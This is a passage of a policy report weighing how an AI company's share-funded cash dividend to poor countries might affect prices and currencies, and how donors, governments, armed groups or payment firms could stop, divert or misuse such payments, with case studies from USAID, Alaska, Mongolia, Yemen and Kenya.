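A fund could start with the $5 billion a year that GiveDirectly hopes to be able to deliver by 2028, which is little more than Malawi alone would need at $264 a person. Spread across the eleven most exposed countries in proportion to their economies, it would equal about 1.3% of their combined output and, on the lower estimate, raise their currencies by about 2%. The fund could increase the sum each year and pause if exports or food supplies suffered. This would give farmers time to raise more hens and traders time to buy another truck. But a slow start only delays the rise in the currency unless the economy grows in the meantime, and it makes poor people wait for money they need now.

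**Central bank reserves.** A central bank can buy the fund's dollars with newly created local money and keep them. This keeps the local currency from rising, but recipients have more money to spend while the country imports no more goods than before, so prices rise. To prevent this, the bank can sell bonds to take money out of circulation. If the bonds pay 20% interest and the dollars earn 4%, each $1 billion held this way costs the bank $160 million a year.

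Economists at the International Monetary Fund, led by Andrew Berg, studied five African countries where aid rose sharply around 2000. Their central banks often kept much of the aid as reserves, and their currencies did not rise much, but the countries got fewer imports from the aid than they could have. Adding to reserves is most useful for smoothing a sudden inflow, or for a country like Malawi that has very few. If a central bank saves most of a permanent dividend, it keeps the country from using that money.

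The Center for Global Development's post recommends increasing supply through better roads and refrigerated transport, and suggests supplying particular foods alongside cash in remote places. Part of the windfall could buy imported trucks and cold stores, which would use up dollars without adding much to local demand. But roads take years to build and need maintenance long after the cash programme has left. Charities such as GiveDirectly are not set up to build them, while development banks often handle roads and cash in separate departments.

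The Chiradzulu trial is testing a cheaper approach, in which researchers tell randomly chosen traders about a month in advance how much their sales are likely to rise. In the north of the district, some traders also get a grant of $500 or $1,000 to buy stock or expand. These grants total $1.7 million, compared with about $70 million for households. Most of the businesses are tiny, with average profits of $65 a month, so a small grant might greatly increase how much they can sell.

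Where large payments work best depends on why prices stay low when the money arrives. If the reason is that local businesses have spare capacity, isolated villages can gain the most, but a very large payment could use up that capacity. If the reason is that goods arrive easily from elsewhere, well-connected villages are safer, although paying too many of them at once could strain their shared suppliers. In Kim and VanVuren's model of Malawi, spreading a fixed budget over as many villages as possible does the most for welfare, mainly because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has received less. The result is therefore weak evidence about the risk to food prices.

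A fund could reasonably pay large lump sums first in places like Khongoni, and smaller regular sums in remote areas while it tracks the price of eggs and other fresh food. It should also pay everyone in a remote village, as the Center for Global Development's post suggests, so that families just above a poverty cutoff do not face higher prices without any extra money. But remote villages are often the poorest, and smaller payments would make them wait longest for the full amount.

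## Who could stop, divert or misuse the payments

A dividend that starts small and grows for many years has to outlast elections, company takeovers and perhaps wars. The funder could stop paying, or its own government could block the money. The receiving government could take the money, use it to replace benefits it already pays, or use it to win votes. The companies and agencies that make the payments also hold recipients' names and fingerprints, which someone could use to harm them.

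### How the United States stopped paying

The United States was the world's largest aid donor when the Trump administration suspended nearly all foreign aid in January 2025. Five weeks later the State Department announced it had cancelled 5,800 awards from USAID, the American aid agency, and 4,100 grants of its own. Human Rights Watch (2025) put the loss at more than 90% of USAID's programming.

Cash programmes fared especially badly in the aid cuts, even though USAID had formally endorsed cash the previous autumn. WRVO (2025) reported that none of GiveDirectly's American-funded pure cash programmes survived. According to GiveDirectly's *Send cash to families impacted by aid cuts*, the charity lost $20 million that it had planned to give to about 38,000 families in Mozambique, Malawi, Morocco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or roughly $526 per family.

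In April 2025 a State Department spokeswoman said that officials had ended some projects for giving people cash or vouchers. She cited "concerns about misuse" and said nobody had been auditing USAID's money, Michigan Public reported. USAID had an inspector general until February, when the president dismissed him a day after his office warned that the aid freeze made it hard to track $8.2 billion in unspent funds.

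Aid groups with contracts sued over nearly $2 billion that they said the government owed them for finished work, according to Good Morning America (2025). In March the US Supreme Court left in place an order to pay for completed work, but in September it let the administration withhold another $4 billion that Congress had approved for future aid. The families who had expected cash had no contracts, so they had no grounds to sue.

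*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) projects 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million children under five, if the US government dismantles USAID's programmes almost completely, according to the summary in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*. Most of those deaths would result from the loss of health care, such as HIV treatment, and few from the loss of cash. The projection relies on comparing countries that received more and less American aid, and it will prove too high if others replace part of the money. Even a small fraction of 14 million deaths would be terrible, and a fund that millions of people depended on for food could do similar harm if it closed suddenly.

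The risk that a donor will pull out is a serious argument for lump sums. A family that has already received $550 still has the roof or cow it bought, whereas one that relies on $22 a month loses that income.

### What binds a company fund

A company fund would not depend directly on who won an election, but far fewer people would decide its future. Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund outright, and its board decides whether to add to it. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations but has made no comparable commitment to any group of recipients. *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that when Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed who would oversee it. The sole owner of a limited liability company can usually rewrite its rules, so the fund's security probably depends on the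 intentions of whoever controls Anthropic.

Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of stockholders can overrule the trustees, and the required majority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment". The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that, under the arrangements in the company's stock market filing, its leaders also have control through a separate entity. That should make it harder for impatient shareholders to take money from the fund. But founders retire, fall out and die, so the promise also has to hold under their successors.

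Independent boards have a mixed record against determined owners. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory. Boycotts followed, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months, according to Fortune (2026). Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept the sales going, and later spun off its ice cream businesses. It could do this because it owned the assets, even though the directors had authority over the mission. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Staff and investors revolted, he returned within five days, and most of the directors left.

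Trammell and Ho consider a world in which rich owners keep giving because each expects the others to give. A shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The Windfall Clause would be more secure because the body receiving the money could take the company to court.

### Alaska, the Eastern Cherokee and Mongolia

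The difference that Yelizarova draws between Alaska's dividend and the legally protected Cherokee payments is real but smaller than it sounds.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund, but not the dividend. From 1982 a formula set each year's payment automatically. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of a dividend that would have been about $2,000, according to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds reduction of PFD*. A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding", as quoted by iNFOnews. The legislature now chooses a sum each year and the governor can reduce it, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017).

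Alaska's dividend formula is still law. In 2026 the state paid nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculates that the formula would have paid about $3,900 per person and that the state kept $1.8 billion. Keithley campaigns against the cuts, but he is right that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. A loss of $2,700 is 9% of income for someone who earns $30,000 and less than 1% for someone who earns $300,000.

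Voters were angry. Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. The legislature has not paid a full dividend since, because Alaska has no income tax or state sales tax, and the dividend and schools both depend on the fund's earnings. Alaska has still paid a dividend every year for more than four decades, a longer record than that of any foreign aid programme for individuals.

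The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, pays its members a share of casino revenue instead of a fixed sum. A 2016 draft of its gaming law, with proposed changes marked, reserves 50% of the revenue from the tribe's two casinos for these payments "at all times", but it also lets a majority of the Tribal Council amend the law (Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, 2016). Under federal rules, a federal official must approve any change to the plan for dividing the money, and the tribe must provide a court or other forum for disputes about it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). But the official checks only that the change is lawful, and federal rules do not require a tribe to pay its members at all (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

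A guaranteed share also falls when revenue does. During one casino slump, the half-yearly payment dropped from $4,473 to $3,892. The guarantee covers only the original two casinos. The tribe has since acquired interests in gambling businesses in other states, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *Ordinance No. 157* (2026) divides that income between general welfare, debt and the running costs of tribal programmes, with no fixed share for individual members. Regulators in Indiana had refused to let profits from the casino there go directly to members, so this was not entirely the tribe's choice. An AI company could create the same gap by putting its most profitable product in a new subsidiary that its pledge did not cover.

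Mongolia's dividend had the weakest foundation of the three. Before the 2008 election, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tögrög from the country's mineral wealth, and the other promised 1.5 million. Payments began in 2010 and reached 21,000 tögrög a month (about $17) in 2011. The mines were not yet earning enough to cover this, so the government spent advances from mining companies, including one from a Chinese buyer for unmined coal. It ended the universal payments in 2012, soon after the next election, and went back to paying only for children. A fund that borrowed against an AI company's expected profits would repeat Mongolia's mistake.

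### The funder's own government

Even if an American fund kept its promises, taxes could keep some of its money from leaving the country. Since January 2026 the United States has taxed remittances at 1% when the sender pays in cash. A fund that sends wire transfers escapes that tax, but Congress could easily extend it, and the first version of the bill set the rate at 5%. In May 2025 the House of Representatives also voted to raise the tax on the largest private foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase. A $74 billion endowment earning 4% a year would owe $296 million annually at the higher rate, instead of $41 million. Anthropic's fund is not a private foundation, so neither rate would currently apply to it.

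A freeze would stop the dividend rather than just shrink it, as a tax would. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York. The following year it moved half of the money to a new foundation in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people, but by early 2025 the trustees had not spent any of it for that purpose. American law lets the president block many kinds of transfer in a declared emergency, and its main humanitarian exemption covers donated goods such as food, clothing and medicine, but not money.

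Moving the fund abroad would offer limited protection, because its main asset would still be shares in an American company and dollar payments usually pass through American banks. Selling the shares gradually and holding assets in several countries would reduce the risk, though each country would then have some power over part of the fund.

### When the receiving government takes the money

Officials can steal money before it enters any payment system. In 2013 Malawian officials and businesspeople used the government's accounting software to pay companies for goods and services they never supplied, then deleted the records. Auditors found about $32 million in such payments over six months of that year. Foreign donors, who had funded much of the national budget, suspended their support to the treasury, so ordinary Malawians lost aid as well as the stolen money.

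Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers looked for theft of this kind in 22 countries that depend heavily on aid. In quarters when the World Bank paid out large sums to a country, its residents' deposits rose in Switzerland, Luxembourg and other havens, but not elsewhere. The increase was about 7.5% of the aid. The researchers could not see who owned the accounts, and some of the money may have been contractors' honest profits. Stolen money that went into property or local banks would not appear in the figures. Sending payments straight to individuals' accounts removes this opportunity for theft, although the receiving government might refuse to allow it.

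A government can also legally capture part of a windfall payment by cutting benefits it already pays. Kenya's Inua Jamii gives a pensioner about $186 a year. If a windfall fund started paying her $264 and the government then ended her pension, she would gain only $78. The treasury would save the other $186, which it might spend on clinics or debt. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in 2010 that each dollar of health aid to governments led them to cut their own health spending by 43 cents or more. Other researchers found that this result depended heavily on a few unusual data points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A funder could require a government to maintain its benefits, but the funder cannot know what the government would have spent otherwise, and its only penalty is to stop paying the recipients.

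Some governments refuse foreign money. Charities in India need a government licence to receive it. In 2020 the authorities froze the bank accounts of Amnesty International's Indian branch, which then closed its operations. Amnesty called this retaliation for its reports on human rights, and the government said the branch had broken the rules on foreign funding. A fund would need the same government's consent to pay India's poor.

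### Cash and votes

The evidence that transfers win votes is weaker than politicians seem to believe. Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared families just above and just below the cutoff for a Uruguayan emergency benefit. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government over its predecessor, and the effect lasted after payments ended. In Mexico, Ana De La O used the random order in which villages had joined a national programme and found that earlier payments increased turnout and the governing party's votes. When Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later corrected errors in the data, the effect disappeared. Young people who received the Ugandan business grants became, if anything, more likely to work for the opposition and vote for it, perhaps because they no longer needed favours from the ruling party.

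Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak found that villagers in Bangladesh gave their local leader some of the credit for a sanitation programme when they did not know why their area had been chosen. Villagers who won a subsidy in a lottery held in public gave the leader no credit. A universal dividend with a published rule would resemble the lottery, so leaders may find it harder to take credit for the payments, but one programme in one country is limited evidence for a worldwide scheme.

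Politicians act as if cash transfers win votes. Brazil's electoral law restricts new benefits in an election year, except in an emergency. In July 2022, three months before the presidential election, Congress amended the constitution to declare a state of emergency. President Jair Bolsonaro's government then admitted millions more families to the main cash benefit and raised it from 400 to 600 reais a month until December. Because every family got the same minimum, people had a reason to register separately, and the number of one-person "families" on the list more than doubled in about a year. Bolsonaro narrowly lost, and did worst in the poor north-east. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment had violated the equality of candidates, too late to affect the result.

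In Maharashtra in 2024, the governing coalition won a landslide after making pre-election payments to women. In September 2025, weeks before voting in Bihar, India's prime minister Narendra Modi launched grants of 10,000 rupees (about $113) by paying 7.5 million women at once, and his alliance won 202 of 243 seats. Neither result is strong evidence that the payments won votes, because nobody can observe the same election without them. In Andhra Pradesh in 2024, a governing party that had made direct cash benefits its central policy fell from 151 seats to 11.

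The main danger for a windfall fund may be that a government demands control over when payments are made, more than that the cash decides an election. A fund could set its payment dates years ahead and send the text messages in its own name, but it would still need a plan for a president who let it operate only if it made a payment in election month.

### Armed authorities in Afghanistan and Yemen

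The Taliban can control who benefits from aid without stealing it, because they license aid groups, approve projects and help choose where the aid goes. The US inspector general for Afghanistan reported in 2025 that Taliban officials had used these powers to steer aid to communities they favoured, often Pashtuns, at the expense of Hazaras and Tajiks. In December 2022 the Taliban banned Afghan women from working for aid groups. Since men outside the family generally cannot interview women there, the ban made it much harder to find widows and other women who live without a man.

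The United States responded to such interference by ending its remaining aid to Afghanistan and Yemen in April 2025. An aid official told Michigan Public that this would leave Afghans "even more dependent on the Taliban".

In Yemen, the UN's World Food Programme found in 2018 that people in Houthi-controlled areas were not getting food that the records showed they had received. The agency wanted to register recipients' fingerprints, but the Houthis refused, and in June 2019 it suspended aid to 850,000 people in the capital for about two months. The Houthis also proposed a 2% levy on aid budgets but dropped it after donors objected. A second dispute, over who should choose recipients, led the agency to stop general food distribution across the north in December 2023. Since then the Houthis have detained dozens of UN employees, and one World Food Programme worker died in their custody in 2025.

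Yet cash did reach families on both sides of the front line. From 2017, a UNICEF programme paid about 1.4 million families with World Bank money, using a pre-war list of welfare recipients. Neither side had drawn up the list to reward its supporters, which probably made it easier for both to accept. But the programme could not add people whom the war had made poor. A funder who expects trouble in a country should therefore make its list early, while most people still agree on it.

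### Harm from the people who hold the data

The Afghan government that fell in 2021 had kept a digital payroll of its soldiers and police, largely to stop commanders from collecting wages for men who did not exist. Each of its roughly half a million records listed the recruit's relatives and two elders who had vouched for the recruit, along with a number linked to fingerprints and iris scans in another database. Then the Taliban took over the ministries. A former commander later told Human Rights Watch that his captors had scanned his fingers and eyes to check his identity. It is unclear how often the Taliban have used the old databases to hunt people, but records kept to prevent fraud could also be used to identify everyone on the payroll and the elders who had vouched for them.

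In Bangladesh, the UN refugee agency and the government registered more than 800,000 Rohingya who had fled Myanmar, and gave them cards that they needed to collect aid. Bangladesh then passed details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar's government so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees in 2020 and 2021, and nearly all said staff had told them only that the data was for aid. The UN agency replied that it had asked for separate permission to share the data and had made clear that refusing would not affect anyone's aid. The interviews are too few to show how many refugees misunderstood, but people who need a card to get food are in a poor position to refuse a data-sharing request that comes with it.

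The problem in Jordan is how families are selected, not a leak or seizure. The country's National Aid Fund ranks families for cash with a formula that used 57 facts about them, including water and electricity use, and a family that owned a car less than five years old could not qualify. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the formula penalised people for things that did not show wealth. A poor family in a badly insulated home with an old refrigerator, for example, may use more electricity than a comfortable one. Because applicants could not find out how much each fact counted, they had little basis for challenging a rejection.

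Payment companies can also take money from recipients. In 2012 South Africa's social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay grants to about 10 million people. The company's parent group also sold loans, insurance and phone credit, and its firms deducted what customers owed from their grant accounts. Many recipients said they had never agreed to the deductions. The Constitutional Court found the contract invalid in 2013. When the contract was due to end in 2017, the agency had no other way to pay the grants, so the court had to let the company continue for another year.

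### What courts have allowed

In September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one, but limited its uses. The government could require an Aadhaar number for benefits paid from public money, but it could not make people link the number to bank accounts or SIM cards. Private companies could not demand it. The authorities had been allowed to keep records of identity checks for five years, and the court cut this to six months. Parliament later let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteer it.

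A dividend paid through an Indian ministry's budget could probably require Aadhaar, while one paid directly by a foreign company's fund probably could not. The choice of route would therefore affect who could be shut out by a failed fingerprint check. The judges accepted the government's assurance that nobody would lose a benefit that way, but cases in Jharkhand and elsewhere suggest that ration shops do not always follow it.

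Kenya's courts have concentrated on procedure. In 2019 the government registered more than 30 million people for a new identity number, the Huduma Namba. In January 2020 the High Court barred it from collecting DNA and the location of people's homes, and said the scheme could go ahead only under proper rules. The government began issuing cards anyway. In October 2021 the court found this unlawful because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data, the same omission that later counted against World. The government then replaced the scheme with another, which the courts have also suspended for a time. A fund that built its Kenyan payments on a single new identity system could be unable to enrol anyone for months.

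### Testing the safeguards

No single safeguard would have prevented most of these failures:

| Safeguard | Would have helped with | Would not have helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment under an independent board | USAID's sudden closure, Unilever's way round its directors | A freeze by the home state, Taliban or Houthi control |
| Individual legal claims | Alaska's cuts, the families who lost USAID cash | Mongolia's lack of money |
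| Several payment providers | South Africa's dependence on one company | A government that bans all of them |
| Minimal data | The Afghan payroll, the Rohingya transfer | Theft from the treasury, payments timed for elections |
| Published audits | Malawi's fake contracts | Openly political decisions, such as Brazil's |
| Appeals | Jordan's rejected families | Groups that the authorities exclude on purpose |

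An endowment protects recipients only if its board owns the assets and can promise payments from them. Suppose an independent trust owned the shares in Anthropic's fund and promised people $264 a year only after setting aside five years of payments for them. If the shares could be sold for $74 billion, the trust could cover about 56 million people at $1,320 each. That is a small part of the 847 million people in extreme poverty, but a change of chief executive could not cut their payments short. Alaska's experience suggests that the trust's rules should protect the payouts as firmly as the principal.

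A legal claim is of little use to recipients who cannot afford to enforce it. The farmer in western Kenya will not hire a lawyer in Delaware to recover $264. The fund's rules could let a local organisation sue on behalf of all recipients. Kenya has capable organisations, such as the Katiba Institute, which helped to win the 2021 identity card case and also took World to court. The fund could also agree in advance to accept rulings from a court or arbitrator in the recipients' own country. Even then, recipients could win their case and still not be paid if the fund's home state froze its money.

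Where several payment providers exist, using more than one limits the harm any one of them can do, at little cost. In parts of rural Kenya, though, only M-Pesa has enough agents. Contracts with providers should also forbid any company from using the payment list to sell loans.

Protecting recipients' data is harder, because most of the other safeguards depend on having some. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a policy of storing fingerprints on a card that the recipient keeps, without a central database. This leaves no list for anyone to seize, but also none to search for duplicates. That trade-off is reasonable for a payment of $27 but more doubtful for one of $264. A universal payment requires no record of anyone's income, livestock or electricity bill. Auditors would still need the names of some recipients to visit, so a fund could give them a small random sample and require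 them to delete it afterwards. The fund should also assume that governments will ask for any data it keeps. Under a 2018 law, American authorities with a warrant can obtain data that an American company stores abroad.

Audits deter theft when someone acts on the findings. Brazil used to choose municipalities for audit by public lottery, and Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated that an audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mainly because officials feared prosecution. This effect is useful but modest, and USAID's experience suggests that a record of audits will not protect a programme from a government that has already decided to end it.

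Appeals work best if people keep getting paid while they wait. Maharashtra suspended payments to 2.6 million recipients. Continuing to pay them during a two-month review would have cost about $94 million, and some of that money would have gone to people who did not qualify. The people who hear appeals should also be independent of the office that made the decision, though in Afghanistan an independent panel would need the Taliban's permission to operate.
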